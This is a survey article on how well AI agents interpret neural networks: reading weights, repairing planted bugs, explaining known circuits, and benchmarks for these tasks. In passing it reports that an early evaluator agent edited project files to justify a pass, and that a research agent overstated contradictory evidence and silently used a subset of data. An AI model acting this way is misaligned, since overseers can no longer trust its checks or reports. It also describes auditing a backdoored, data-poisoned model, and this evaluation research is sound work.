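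In a more technical paper that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model and found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest. Short descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison passages were random, so even a rough description might do well. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

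Shone and Dunlap offer some independent support. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An agent that looked only at which texts activate the neuron could easily miss that it does the same thing for these unrelated subjects.

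Other researchers were more sceptical. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. This is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

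The number of neurons involved is one reason to expect difficulty. Tigges and colleagues had shown that, in the part of the model they studied, only a small share of the neurons matters much for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models of different sizes need if the same rise in error is allowed. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

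If Cammarata is right, skill at describing individual components should carry over reasonably well from compiled networks to language models. Agents would still have little practice at combining the descriptions, because the circuits in AgenticInterpBench are so small.

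## Agents reading the weights of small trained networks

Most trained networks have no ground-truth description of their mechanism, but the people who train a network know its task. They can give an agent the weights and check whether it recovers the task, or a relationship or fault they planted. Several groups ran such tests in November 2026. The best current models passed many of them, though often without working out how the network computes its answers.

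### Naming a game from its weights

Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to read trained networks as well as write new ones. They used PPO to train networks for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, then put each network's 17,253 weights into a prompt as text. Astra identified all four games correctly, without tools or a list of games to choose from.

Goworek and colleagues repeated the test three times per network, and both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of 12 right. Both models fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within each matrix, so they weren't just guessing from the prompt. This control is important because some models do guess. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "Pac-Man" in seven of eight trials on shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

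An agent can name these games from the first layer alone. The input is a 10×10 grid with five channels: the player, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The prompt labels the channels. Each of the 500 inputs has 32 weights leading to the first hidden layer, so that layer holds 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. Training turns them into a map of the game:

1. An input is 1 if its kind of object is on its square, and 0 otherwise.
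2. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so an input of 0 causes no change.
3. If an object never visits a square, the 32 weights for that square keep their small starting values.
4. If the object does visit the square, training can make those weights much larger.

The size of a square's weights in one channel is √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₃₂²). In the player channel, this is large along the bottom row in Breakout, where the paddle moves, and along the corridors of the maze in Pac-Man. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) calculated these sizes with three lines of Python and argued that a person could name at least three of the four games from the heatmaps. It is impressive that Astra can do something similar without running code, but the calculation ignores the layers that choose the moves.

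### Three new games

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra reads more than the layout by training networks on three games not in the original experiment and asking Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the game's name | That "do nothing" hits the mole |
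| An asteroid falls towards a ship that shoots at it | The target on the bottom row and the moving hazards | That the ship fires the hazards |
| A player on the middle row shoots up and down | The player's fixed row, and the shooting in one run of three | That missed shots wrap around the screen |

Astra worked out the layout from the weights. An earlier, less trained Whac-A-Mole network used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. It described the asteroid game's board almost correctly but called the game "Frogger" in all three runs.

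In its best run on the shooting game, Astra noticed that the player never leaves the middle row, yet "up" and "down" have strong, specialised weights. It inferred, with 64% confidence, that these actions fire at targets. The inference required combining information from both ends of the network.

Some of the facts that Astra missed may not be recoverable from the weights. The weights determine when the network chooses "up", but whether that moves the player or fires a shot depends on the game's code. A fairer test of mechanism would require Astra to predict which move the network will choose in a given position and explain why.

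### What "native" reading includes

Takehi and colleagues described Astra as "natively" reading weights. The programmer Matthew Honnibal objected that the word covers very different kinds of access. As Goworek and colleagues summarise the objection, only three of the original experiments used raw weights alone. All the experiments on language models let Astra use Python, and the one on a Qwen model also let it run the network.

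The kind of access an agent has can determine whether it succeeds. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Astra had to pick out a sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. Astra scored 0 out of 4 from the weights alone, but got all three pairs right with a tool for inspecting attention.

Goworek and colleagues also had Astra audit two language models, each with 190 million parameters, with access to their weight files but without running code or calculations. One model had learned from poisoned data to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra identified that model in all 10 runs when the poisoned data was mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

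Astra never found the trigger, even when it chose the right model. In the 10 successful runs, it relied on a few rare tokens whose vectors had clearly changed during training in only one of the two models. It mistook these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the random text that the poisoned model had learned to output. Scoring only the choice of model would have hidden this mistake.

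### Right structure, wrong classes

An agent can also find real structure in the weights but rely on memory to interpret it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text, with no tools and no dataset or class names.

Some of the networks had learned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude named the dataset correctly for two such networks, and the output weights do separate vehicles from animals.

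Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes neither the computation nor the accuracy. Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, but concluded that the groups matched the standard order. It read automobile and truck as deer and horse, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

The same thing happened with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly linked a green feature to output 4, which was "trees", but called that output "frog". It was 70% confident that the images were animal photographs.

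By contrast, Claude was good at calculations involving a few numbers. In one case it worked out that a network had received about three training updates. The network used batch normalisation, which stores a running variance for each channel. The stored value starts at 1, and each update replaces it with 90% of the old value plus 10% of the current batch's variance. If a channel barely varies, its stored value after *n* updates is about 0.9ⁿ, so values near 0.729, or 0.9³, suggest three updates.

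Ahmed ran the renumbering test only once, and its prompt encouraged Claude to name a well-known dataset. Following 125,000 weights by hand may also be infeasible for any reader. The study is therefore better evidence of how Claude fills gaps when it can't calculate than of what it could find with code. Renumbering the outputs would be a useful control with or without code.

### Whether reading gets worse with size

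Oksanen's results suggest that current models can read a very small network without code. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable correctly described a trained 253-weight network that steers a tractor. Oksanen could check their descriptions against an exact calculation of how the tractor and network respond to small steering errors.

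In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) measured the effects of network size. They simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained networks to predict death within a month. The inputs included ten made-up laboratory values, so medical knowledge couldn't reveal the planted relationships. In some datasets, a value *v* added 0.9 × max(*v* − 6, 0) to the log-odds of death, so a value of 8 added 1.8. In others, the risk rose only when two values were both high.

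Astra had to write a simple formula that imitated the network. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if the formula gave it the right direction and at least half its strength in the network. They also measured the overall fit with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Weights in the network | Access | Relationships recovered | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Weights as text | 12 of 12 | 0.41 to 0.89 |
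| 1,217 | Weights as text | 5 of 6 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| 3,457 | Weights as text | 4 of 6 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 353 to 38,401 | Calculation tool | 39 of 39 | 0.88 to 0.98 |

The decline between 353 and 3,457 weights comes from two failures, and both would occur among the larger networks by chance about one time in ten. But six more runs with clearer instructions also succeeded only four times, and repeated runs on the larger networks often gave very different answers. Astra failed because it approximated the network with a straight line around an average patient, after writing that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. A straight line has no thresholds or interactions, so it can't represent either kind of planted relationship.

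With the calculation tool, the decline disappeared. Astra recovered every relationship in networks more than ten times as large. In 21 runs on networks with no planted relationships, it never reported any of the relationships planted in the other networks. The size limit therefore came from how much arithmetic Astra could do without the tool, rather than from the kind of network it could analyse.

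The tool worked equally well when it exposed only the network's predictions, because the planted relationships describe how the output depends on the inputs. An agent can discover them by changing one or two laboratory values at a time, as in FIND. Liu and Yang's scoring didn't require the agent to identify a mechanism, so their result doesn't show that an agent can find one without the weights.

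Weights can also reveal behaviour that would take too long to find through queries. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra had to calculate how many steps a small recurrent network would take before its outputs repeated. The answer could exceed 10¹³, while one permitted run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra found six counters in the weights, read the period of each, and calculated the answer from them. It solved all 20 versions without running the network. But exact counters are more typical of written networks than trained ones, so this result is weak evidence of how well agents can read a trained mechanism.

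### Reading with calculations but without runs

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) allows numerical analysis but prohibits running the network. Ten of its 42 tasks test weight reading. An agent may have to identify the environment in which a network was trained, or compare a language model's weights before and after a later round of training to work out which concept it learned. It may also have to find the induction heads in a transformer without its input and output embeddings.

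The benchmark's software tries to distinguish permitted analysis of the weights from a disguised run of the network. It tracks operations on the weights and looks for sequences in which an agent applies a layer to activations, then a nonlinear function, then another layer. The benchmark also rearranges or rotates the hidden dimensions without changing what the network computes, so an agent can't rely on remembering where things are in a public model.

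| Model | Weight-reading score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.470 |

The score mainly measures accuracy, and its maximum is 1. The ranking is tentative because GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek attempted each task once, while the Claude models attempted each twice. The software gives zero to any run it flags for possible rule-breaking, and nobody had reviewed the flagged runs. Over the whole benchmark, it flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and one of Sonnet's 77, so Opus's true lead could be larger.

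Finding an induction head comes closer to explaining a mechanism than naming a game does. But induction heads and their signature in the weights are already known. A high score shows that the agent can apply an established method, and is weaker evidence that it could explain a component nobody has described before.

### Repairing trained networks with planted bugs

*Bench the Weights*, which Faro and colleagues released on November 27, 2026, has 42 problems that use public trained networks. The networks have 1 million to 230 million parameters and perform tasks such as classifying text and images. Nobody can fully explain how these networks work, but the evaluator knows exactly which weights a bug-writing agent changed, so the problems have known answers.

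The bugs move, reorder or change the sign of existing weights. In Faro and colleagues' example of a small digit classifier, one bug mirrors the patterns that six units respond to, and another sends those units' outputs to the wrong places in the next layer. Fixing only one of these two bugs hardly improves the classifier.

Each problem has to meet three conditions:

- The changed weights look like normal trained weights.
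- Shortcuts such as refitting a layer recover less than half of the lost performance, and undoing any one bug recovers less than 20%.
- The bug-writing agent can find a complete repair with the same tools and limits as the agent being tested.

Within its 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, the agent being tested can write Python and edit up to 3% of the weights, but can't use gradients. Its score is

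recovery = (repaired − broken) / (original − broken),

where each term is the network's performance on hidden examples. If the bugs cut accuracy from 71% to 12% and the agent raises it to 49%, recovery is 37/59, or 63%.

GPT-6.2 Astra had an average recovery of 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 10% to 38% for most other models. On 11 of the problems, no model reached the 75% recovery required to count as solving the problem.

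Faro and colleagues tested the effect of more time on nine of the problems. The two-hour runs also allowed 1,000 forward passes.

| Model | Recovery in 25 minutes | Recovery in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 58% |

They attribute the gains to the extra time rather than the extra passes, because in the two-hour runs Neon used a median of only 93 of its 1,000 passes and Sol used 116. But both figures exceed the short runs' limit of 50, and Opus used a median of 303, so the extra passes probably helped too. Either way, a low score in the standard test often means an agent is slow rather than unable to repair the network.

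Thirteen of the 19 models edited or correctly suspected a changed part in at least two-thirds of their runs. In 85% of the cases where agents undid a correct edit, the edit had not improved the score. On one text classifier, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both repaired the first of two faults. Fable undid its repair because the score hadn't changed. Astra kept its repair because the repaired layers now looked like the undamaged ones, and it then found the second fault.

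Astra reasoned soundly from evidence inside the network. But an agent can recognise an abnormal layer by comparing it with neighbouring layers, without knowing how the classifier decides what a text is about. Faro and colleagues can verify a diagnosis of the bug but not an explanation of the rest of the network.

### What a correct answer requires

The tests differ in what the evaluator can check, and in how an agent could pass without understanding the mechanism.

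| Task | What the evaluator knows | A way to pass without the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game | The game | Map where objects appear |
| Describe a classifier's outputs | The class of each output | Remember the usual label order |
| Recover a planted relationship | How the inputs affect the output | Query the network |
| Repair planted bugs | The changed weights | Compare damaged layers with healthy ones |

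Evaluators could make the first two tests harder to pass this way by training networks on games that share a layout but reward different strategies, and by renumbering every classifier's outputs. For planted relationships, they could ask the agent to predict the effect of disabling particular units, which the agent can't learn from queries alone.

The repair task is already hard to pass by guessing, because the edits have to work on hidden examples. It gives the strongest evidence here that an agent can use what it finds in a trained network. But the repair involves only a small share of the weights, whereas ARC's standard for AlgZoo requires an explanation good enough to calculate the whole network's accuracy.

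## Agents explaining circuits in trained language models

An agent can repair a trained network without being able to explain the parts it doesn't change. Two groups have tested explanation more directly by asking agents for the role of each component in circuits that people had already localised in trained language models. Nobody designed these circuits, so the reference answers come from human analysis.

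### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

After testing their agent HyVE on known circuits, Khan and colleagues ran it on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Given "42+20+15=", the model has to produce "77" as the next token.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had found this circuit by removing as much of the computation as they could:

1. In the first 15 layers, they stopped the tokens from sharing information. They replaced each token's vector with its average over many other sums that had the same token in that place.
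2. In the next two layers, only the last token could read from the others.
3. In the remaining layers, no token could read from any other, apart from a token that marks the start of the text.

The reduced model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Information about all three numbers can therefore reach the last token within two layers, and only a few attention heads in those layers mattered.

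Khan and colleagues selected ten components, but the earlier paper doesn't give a role for each. They wrote the reference roles themselves after running experiments on 99 sums that the model solves. They zeroed components, cut single attention connections, and patched in outputs from sums with one number changed. In this table, "15.3" means head 3 in layer 15.

| Component | Reference role | Accuracy without it |
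|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries the first number | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Carries the second number | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Carries the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for the third number | 98%, or 41% if 15.3 is also off |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for the third number | No drop, or 12% if 15.3 and 15.31 are also off |
| MLP 20 | Prepares features for later layers | 74% |
| MLP 29 | Resembles the answer but isn't needed | 100% |
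| MLP 31 | Resembles the answer but isn't needed | 99% |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | Resemble the answer but aren't needed | 100% for each |

The last four components are deliberate decoys. When an agent removes components one at a time, removing any of these four or either of the two backups has almost no effect on accuracy.

Three people rated each description, and the majority decided. The last two columns give half credit for partly correct descriptions.

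| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Score here | Score on known circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Claude's work on head 16.1 was good research. Claude saw that the head attends to the third number and hypothesised that the head is the main carrier. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, so Claude rejected the hypothesis and proposed that the head is a backup. It then removed the head together with the two stronger carriers, and accuracy fell much further than when it removed only those two.

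Gemini often mistook a signal that correlates with the answer for a cause of the answer. This mistake is easy to make with MLP 31. The model hardly needs this layer, but when Khan and colleagues applied the logit lens to its output, the correct sum was among the top five tokens for 57% of the prompts. The signal also wasn't specific to the answer. The correct sum had an average score of 15.7, while the three original numbers scored about 15 and the sums of two of them about 14.5. An agent could have discovered this by checking a few other numbers.

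### What the reversal suggests

Gemini's explanations of the known circuits were judged the best, though its lead over Claude in describing components was only 0.01. The reversal between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is clearer, since GPT-5.4 was well behind Gemini on the known circuits but far ahead of it on this circuit.

The known circuits may not have tested whether an agent can tell if a component contributes to the answer, which mattered on the Llama circuit. Every component on an AgenticInterpBench list belongs to the circuit, and the training penalises backups, so an agent that assumes each component contributes will always be right. On the Llama circuit, that assumption is wrong for four of the ten components. The quality of an agent's experiments on known circuits also didn't predict which agent would do best on Llama. GPT-5.4's experiments were the soundest of the three agents' and Claude's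 were the weakest, but Claude did best on Llama.

One circuit can't establish that the ranking really changes. Five of the ten components carry numbers to the last token and four are decoys of a similar kind, so the ten aren't independent tests, and one recurring mistake could account for most of Gemini's errors. Khan and colleagues also report only one set of ratings for each model, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. The higher scores of Claude and GPT-5.4 don't show that this circuit was easier, because people rated these descriptions while language models judged the others.

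Some of the reference roles are debatable too. When Khan and colleagues patched MLP 29 with its output from a different sum, the score of that sum's answer rose by about 1.3 relative to the score of the correct answer, but the model never changed its answer. They classify the layer as redundant because accuracy didn't fall, but an agent could reasonably describe it as a small contributor to the answer.

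Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have remembered some of this from *All for One*, published in September 2025. That paper had already named the three main carriers and reported that heads 26.3 and 28.18 predict the answer while attending mostly to the start token. Khan and colleagues say it appeared after the models' training data ended, but this is uncertain for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's page on the model gives January 2026 as the end of its training data and August 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for the training data. *All for One* didn't describe head 16.1 as a backup, so Claude probably found this through its experiments.

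### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their Claude-based agent more broadly, on six published circuits in models from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Two of the circuits perform the Mary-and-John task. The other four complete a range of years, form an acronym, recall an object's colour, and recall which object is in a given box. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components.

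Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot baseline that used the same language model. The baseline couldn't choose experiments. It received attention patterns, logit-lens readings and patching results for ten prompts, with randomly chosen partner prompts for the patches, and had to describe each component straight away. Both systems often agreed with the published descriptions, and neither was consistently better.

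This is probably partly because the agent started with much of the same information. Attention patterns and logit-lens readings are often enough to guess a head's general role. The scoring also gave no credit for finer detail, because a judge only had to match each explanation to the closest of two to seven published descriptions.

The agent's report on head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, illustrates this. The agent tested new sentences and concluded that the head works for people's names but not for companies. This conclusion is more specific than the published description, but it couldn't raise the score. The agent also concluded that the head carries positional information rather than a particular name, but according to the published analysis, the head copies the name. A judge could still match the report to "name mover" and overlook the disagreement.

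Experiments did help on known circuits, where the descriptions in the answer key are more specific. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's validation stage, Claude's description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and Gemini's from 0.59 to 0.53. GPT-5.4's fell by only 0.01, perhaps because its code failed so often.

### Disputed labels and remembered answers

Besides the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M, Haklay and colleagues found doubtful labels in the circuit for prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the". The original analysis labels 40 of the circuit's heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it. Over 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 gave their highest attention to the correct object more than half the time. One head did so in 2% of cases. For another, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt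 first in 66% of cases.

The label may still be a fair summary of what these heads do together, but it is a poor standard for grading descriptions of individual heads, because an agent could lose points for describing the weakest ones accurately.

Recall of published findings is harder to detect than a doubtful label. Claude could list the heads of the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, but during its analysis it never mentioned recognising the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, and its answers were imperfect even though it knew the findings. A researcher who read only the reports would have had little reason to suspect recall. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the circuit, although it got some of the heads wrong.

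A plausible guess can have the same effect. Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, but it came close to the published account by suggesting that the model links each object to its box, finds the box in the question, and copies the object to the end.

### The noise experiment

Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning by corrupting the experimental results. If the agent was reciting what it remembered about the Mary-and-John circuit, bad data shouldn't matter much. They shuffled the numbers that each tool returned and mixed them with the real ones:

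(1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result.

At noise level *α* = 0 the agent sees the real data, and at *α* = 1 it sees only shuffled data. Both the agent and the one-shot baseline did much worse when *α* was above 0.7. Claude had the same prompts and the same head numbers at every noise level, so memory alone can't explain its normal performance.

The scores hardly changed at lower noise levels, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the correct name. At *α* = 0.5, the agent would see about 40% on the correct name and 40% on a random word. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the correct name will get high attention each time while the false peaks fall on different words, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. At *α* = 0.9, the correct name would get only about 8% and a random word about 72%.

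A stable score at *α* = 0.5 could therefore come from memory or from good analysis. Memory could also have contributed when the data were clean, for example by helping the agent find the right hypothesis sooner. The experiment shows that the agent needs the evidence, but it can't measure how much memory adds.

### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. A head's weights have two parts. The KQ part determines where the head attends, and the OV part determines what it copies from there. For heads *h*₁ and *h*₂, the distance is

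dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

JSD_KQ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the two heads exchange their KQ parts. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. JSD_OV is the same measure for the OV parts. Haklay and colleagues calculated the distances on 40 prompts per task.

They then used the distances to evaluate groups of heads that supposedly share a role. Let *a* be a head's average distance to the rest of its group, and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

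(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads, and the agent's columns cover repeated runs.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
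| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were clearly better than random ones, and its best attempt beat the published groups on three of the five circuits. The one-shot baseline again did about as well as the agent. On four circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. On Pythia-160M, which has the doubtful previous-token head, score and agreement were almost unrelated. Either the published groups or the metric could be flawed.

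The metric only evaluates groups, so a perfect group with a completely wrong description gets a full score. It covers attention heads but not MLP layers. The published groups score no higher than 0.21, so heads with the same label are often far from interchangeable. This may be because heads in different layers need their input in different forms. A swap could then fail even if the heads do the same job. The metric could also score unrelated heads as interchangeable, because swapping two heads that barely affect the output, such as backups and decoys, changes little.

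Haklay and colleagues describe the metric as a proof of concept. For now, its best use may be to choose the most coherent of several runs by the same agent.

### Grading the research by running it again

Another way to evaluate an agent without an answer key is to check whether its evidence supports its conclusion. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that reads a project's plan, code and report and then reruns the experiments. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

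Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 interpretability projects, ten by people and 20 by an AI agent. In one of its projects, the agent tested a hypothesis about the Mary-and-John circuit by measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained when only the circuit was active. A good circuit should keep most of that preference. The result was −4.2%, meaning the circuit alone slightly favored the wrong name, but the agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was relying on what it remembered of the published research.

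In a project on acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and found that the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, though the human reviewer had found nothing wrong.

Across the 30 projects, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had identified, and another 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of all checks. When it could read the files but not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%, partly because it marked too many things as failures.

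The figure of 51 may be too high, because a check counted as failed if any of three automated runs flagged it, which would make false alarms more likely. The reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer. Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

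In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. One agent had "validated" a circuit component by checking that it was on the agent's own list. Tan added that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator. Compiled transformers could help because their circuits are known. Researchers could give MechEvalAgent several reports on one, some with deliberate errors, and count how many of the errors it catches.

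Rerunning an experiment can't show whether it was the right one to run. If an agent applied the logit lens to MLP 31 in Llama and concluded that the layer writes the answer, MechEvalAgent would get the same readings by rerunning this. To find the flaw, it would also have to notice that the agent never tested whether the model needs the layer.

### Finding features with a human reference

Tan and colleagues' *SAEScientist-Bench*, which tests agents on finding individual features, also uses a human reference. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had the best overall score of the ten agents at 65.8, while the experts' features scored 85.6.

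The overall score averages selectivity, steering (how far the feature pushes the model's output towards the concept) and a third measure, based on how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all the other features:

100 × 2*r*(expert) / (*r*(agent) + *r*(expert)),

where *r* is a feature's average rank and 1 is the strongest. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese had an average rank of 642.6, and the experts' feature had 13, so the agent scored 4.0 out of a possible 200. Yet its feature was equally selective and steered the model slightly better, with a score of 88.8 compared with 85.0.

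The experts' feature also failed a test the agent designed. It responded more strongly to an English text about the Portuguese language (33.7) than to a passage in Portuguese (21.0). GPT-5.6 Sol's feature scored 0 on the English text and 7.0 on the Portuguese one, so the agent's feature was arguably the purer one for Portuguese text here. The official evaluation rated both as perfectly selective, but Tan and colleagues had used the evaluation texts to choose most of the experts' features, which gave those features an advantage.

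The experts' feature for property listings is a weak reference for a different reason. It scored 39 for steering, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94, though those two made the output incoherent in 33% and 53% of cases.

On average, though, the agents' features steered much worse than the experts'. The agents could only measure how features respond to text, so they couldn't test steering before submitting an answer. This can't explain the whole gap, because people also chose most of the experts' features by looking at how those features respond to text.

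The agents usually found good candidates. The experts' feature appeared in Claude Opus 5's search results in 57 of 60 attempts, but Claude submitted it in only 25. In 27 of the others, it tested the feature and chose a different one. Claude Opus 5 found it harder to decide between candidates than to find them, whereas GPT-4's main problem on FIND had been finding inputs that triggered the function.

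### What known circuits avoid and what they leave out

Known circuits largely avoid these problems of recall and disputed answers, and researchers can build new circuits if the answers leak into training data. SIIT leaves some details open, but this uncertainty is much smaller than the uncertainty about the 40 "value fetchers".

The drawback is that the builder decides in advance which difficulties the agent will face. The Llama circuit also contains backups and decoys, and many of the heads that track objects in boxes fit their description only some of the time.

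Researchers could add some of these difficulties without losing the ground truth. The InterpBench models already contain attention heads outside the circuit, so an evaluator could include a few in the list of components and check whether the agent reports that the model doesn't need them. Backups would take more work, because SIIT penalises them. A written network could include one, such as a second head that supplies a number only when the first head's output is missing.
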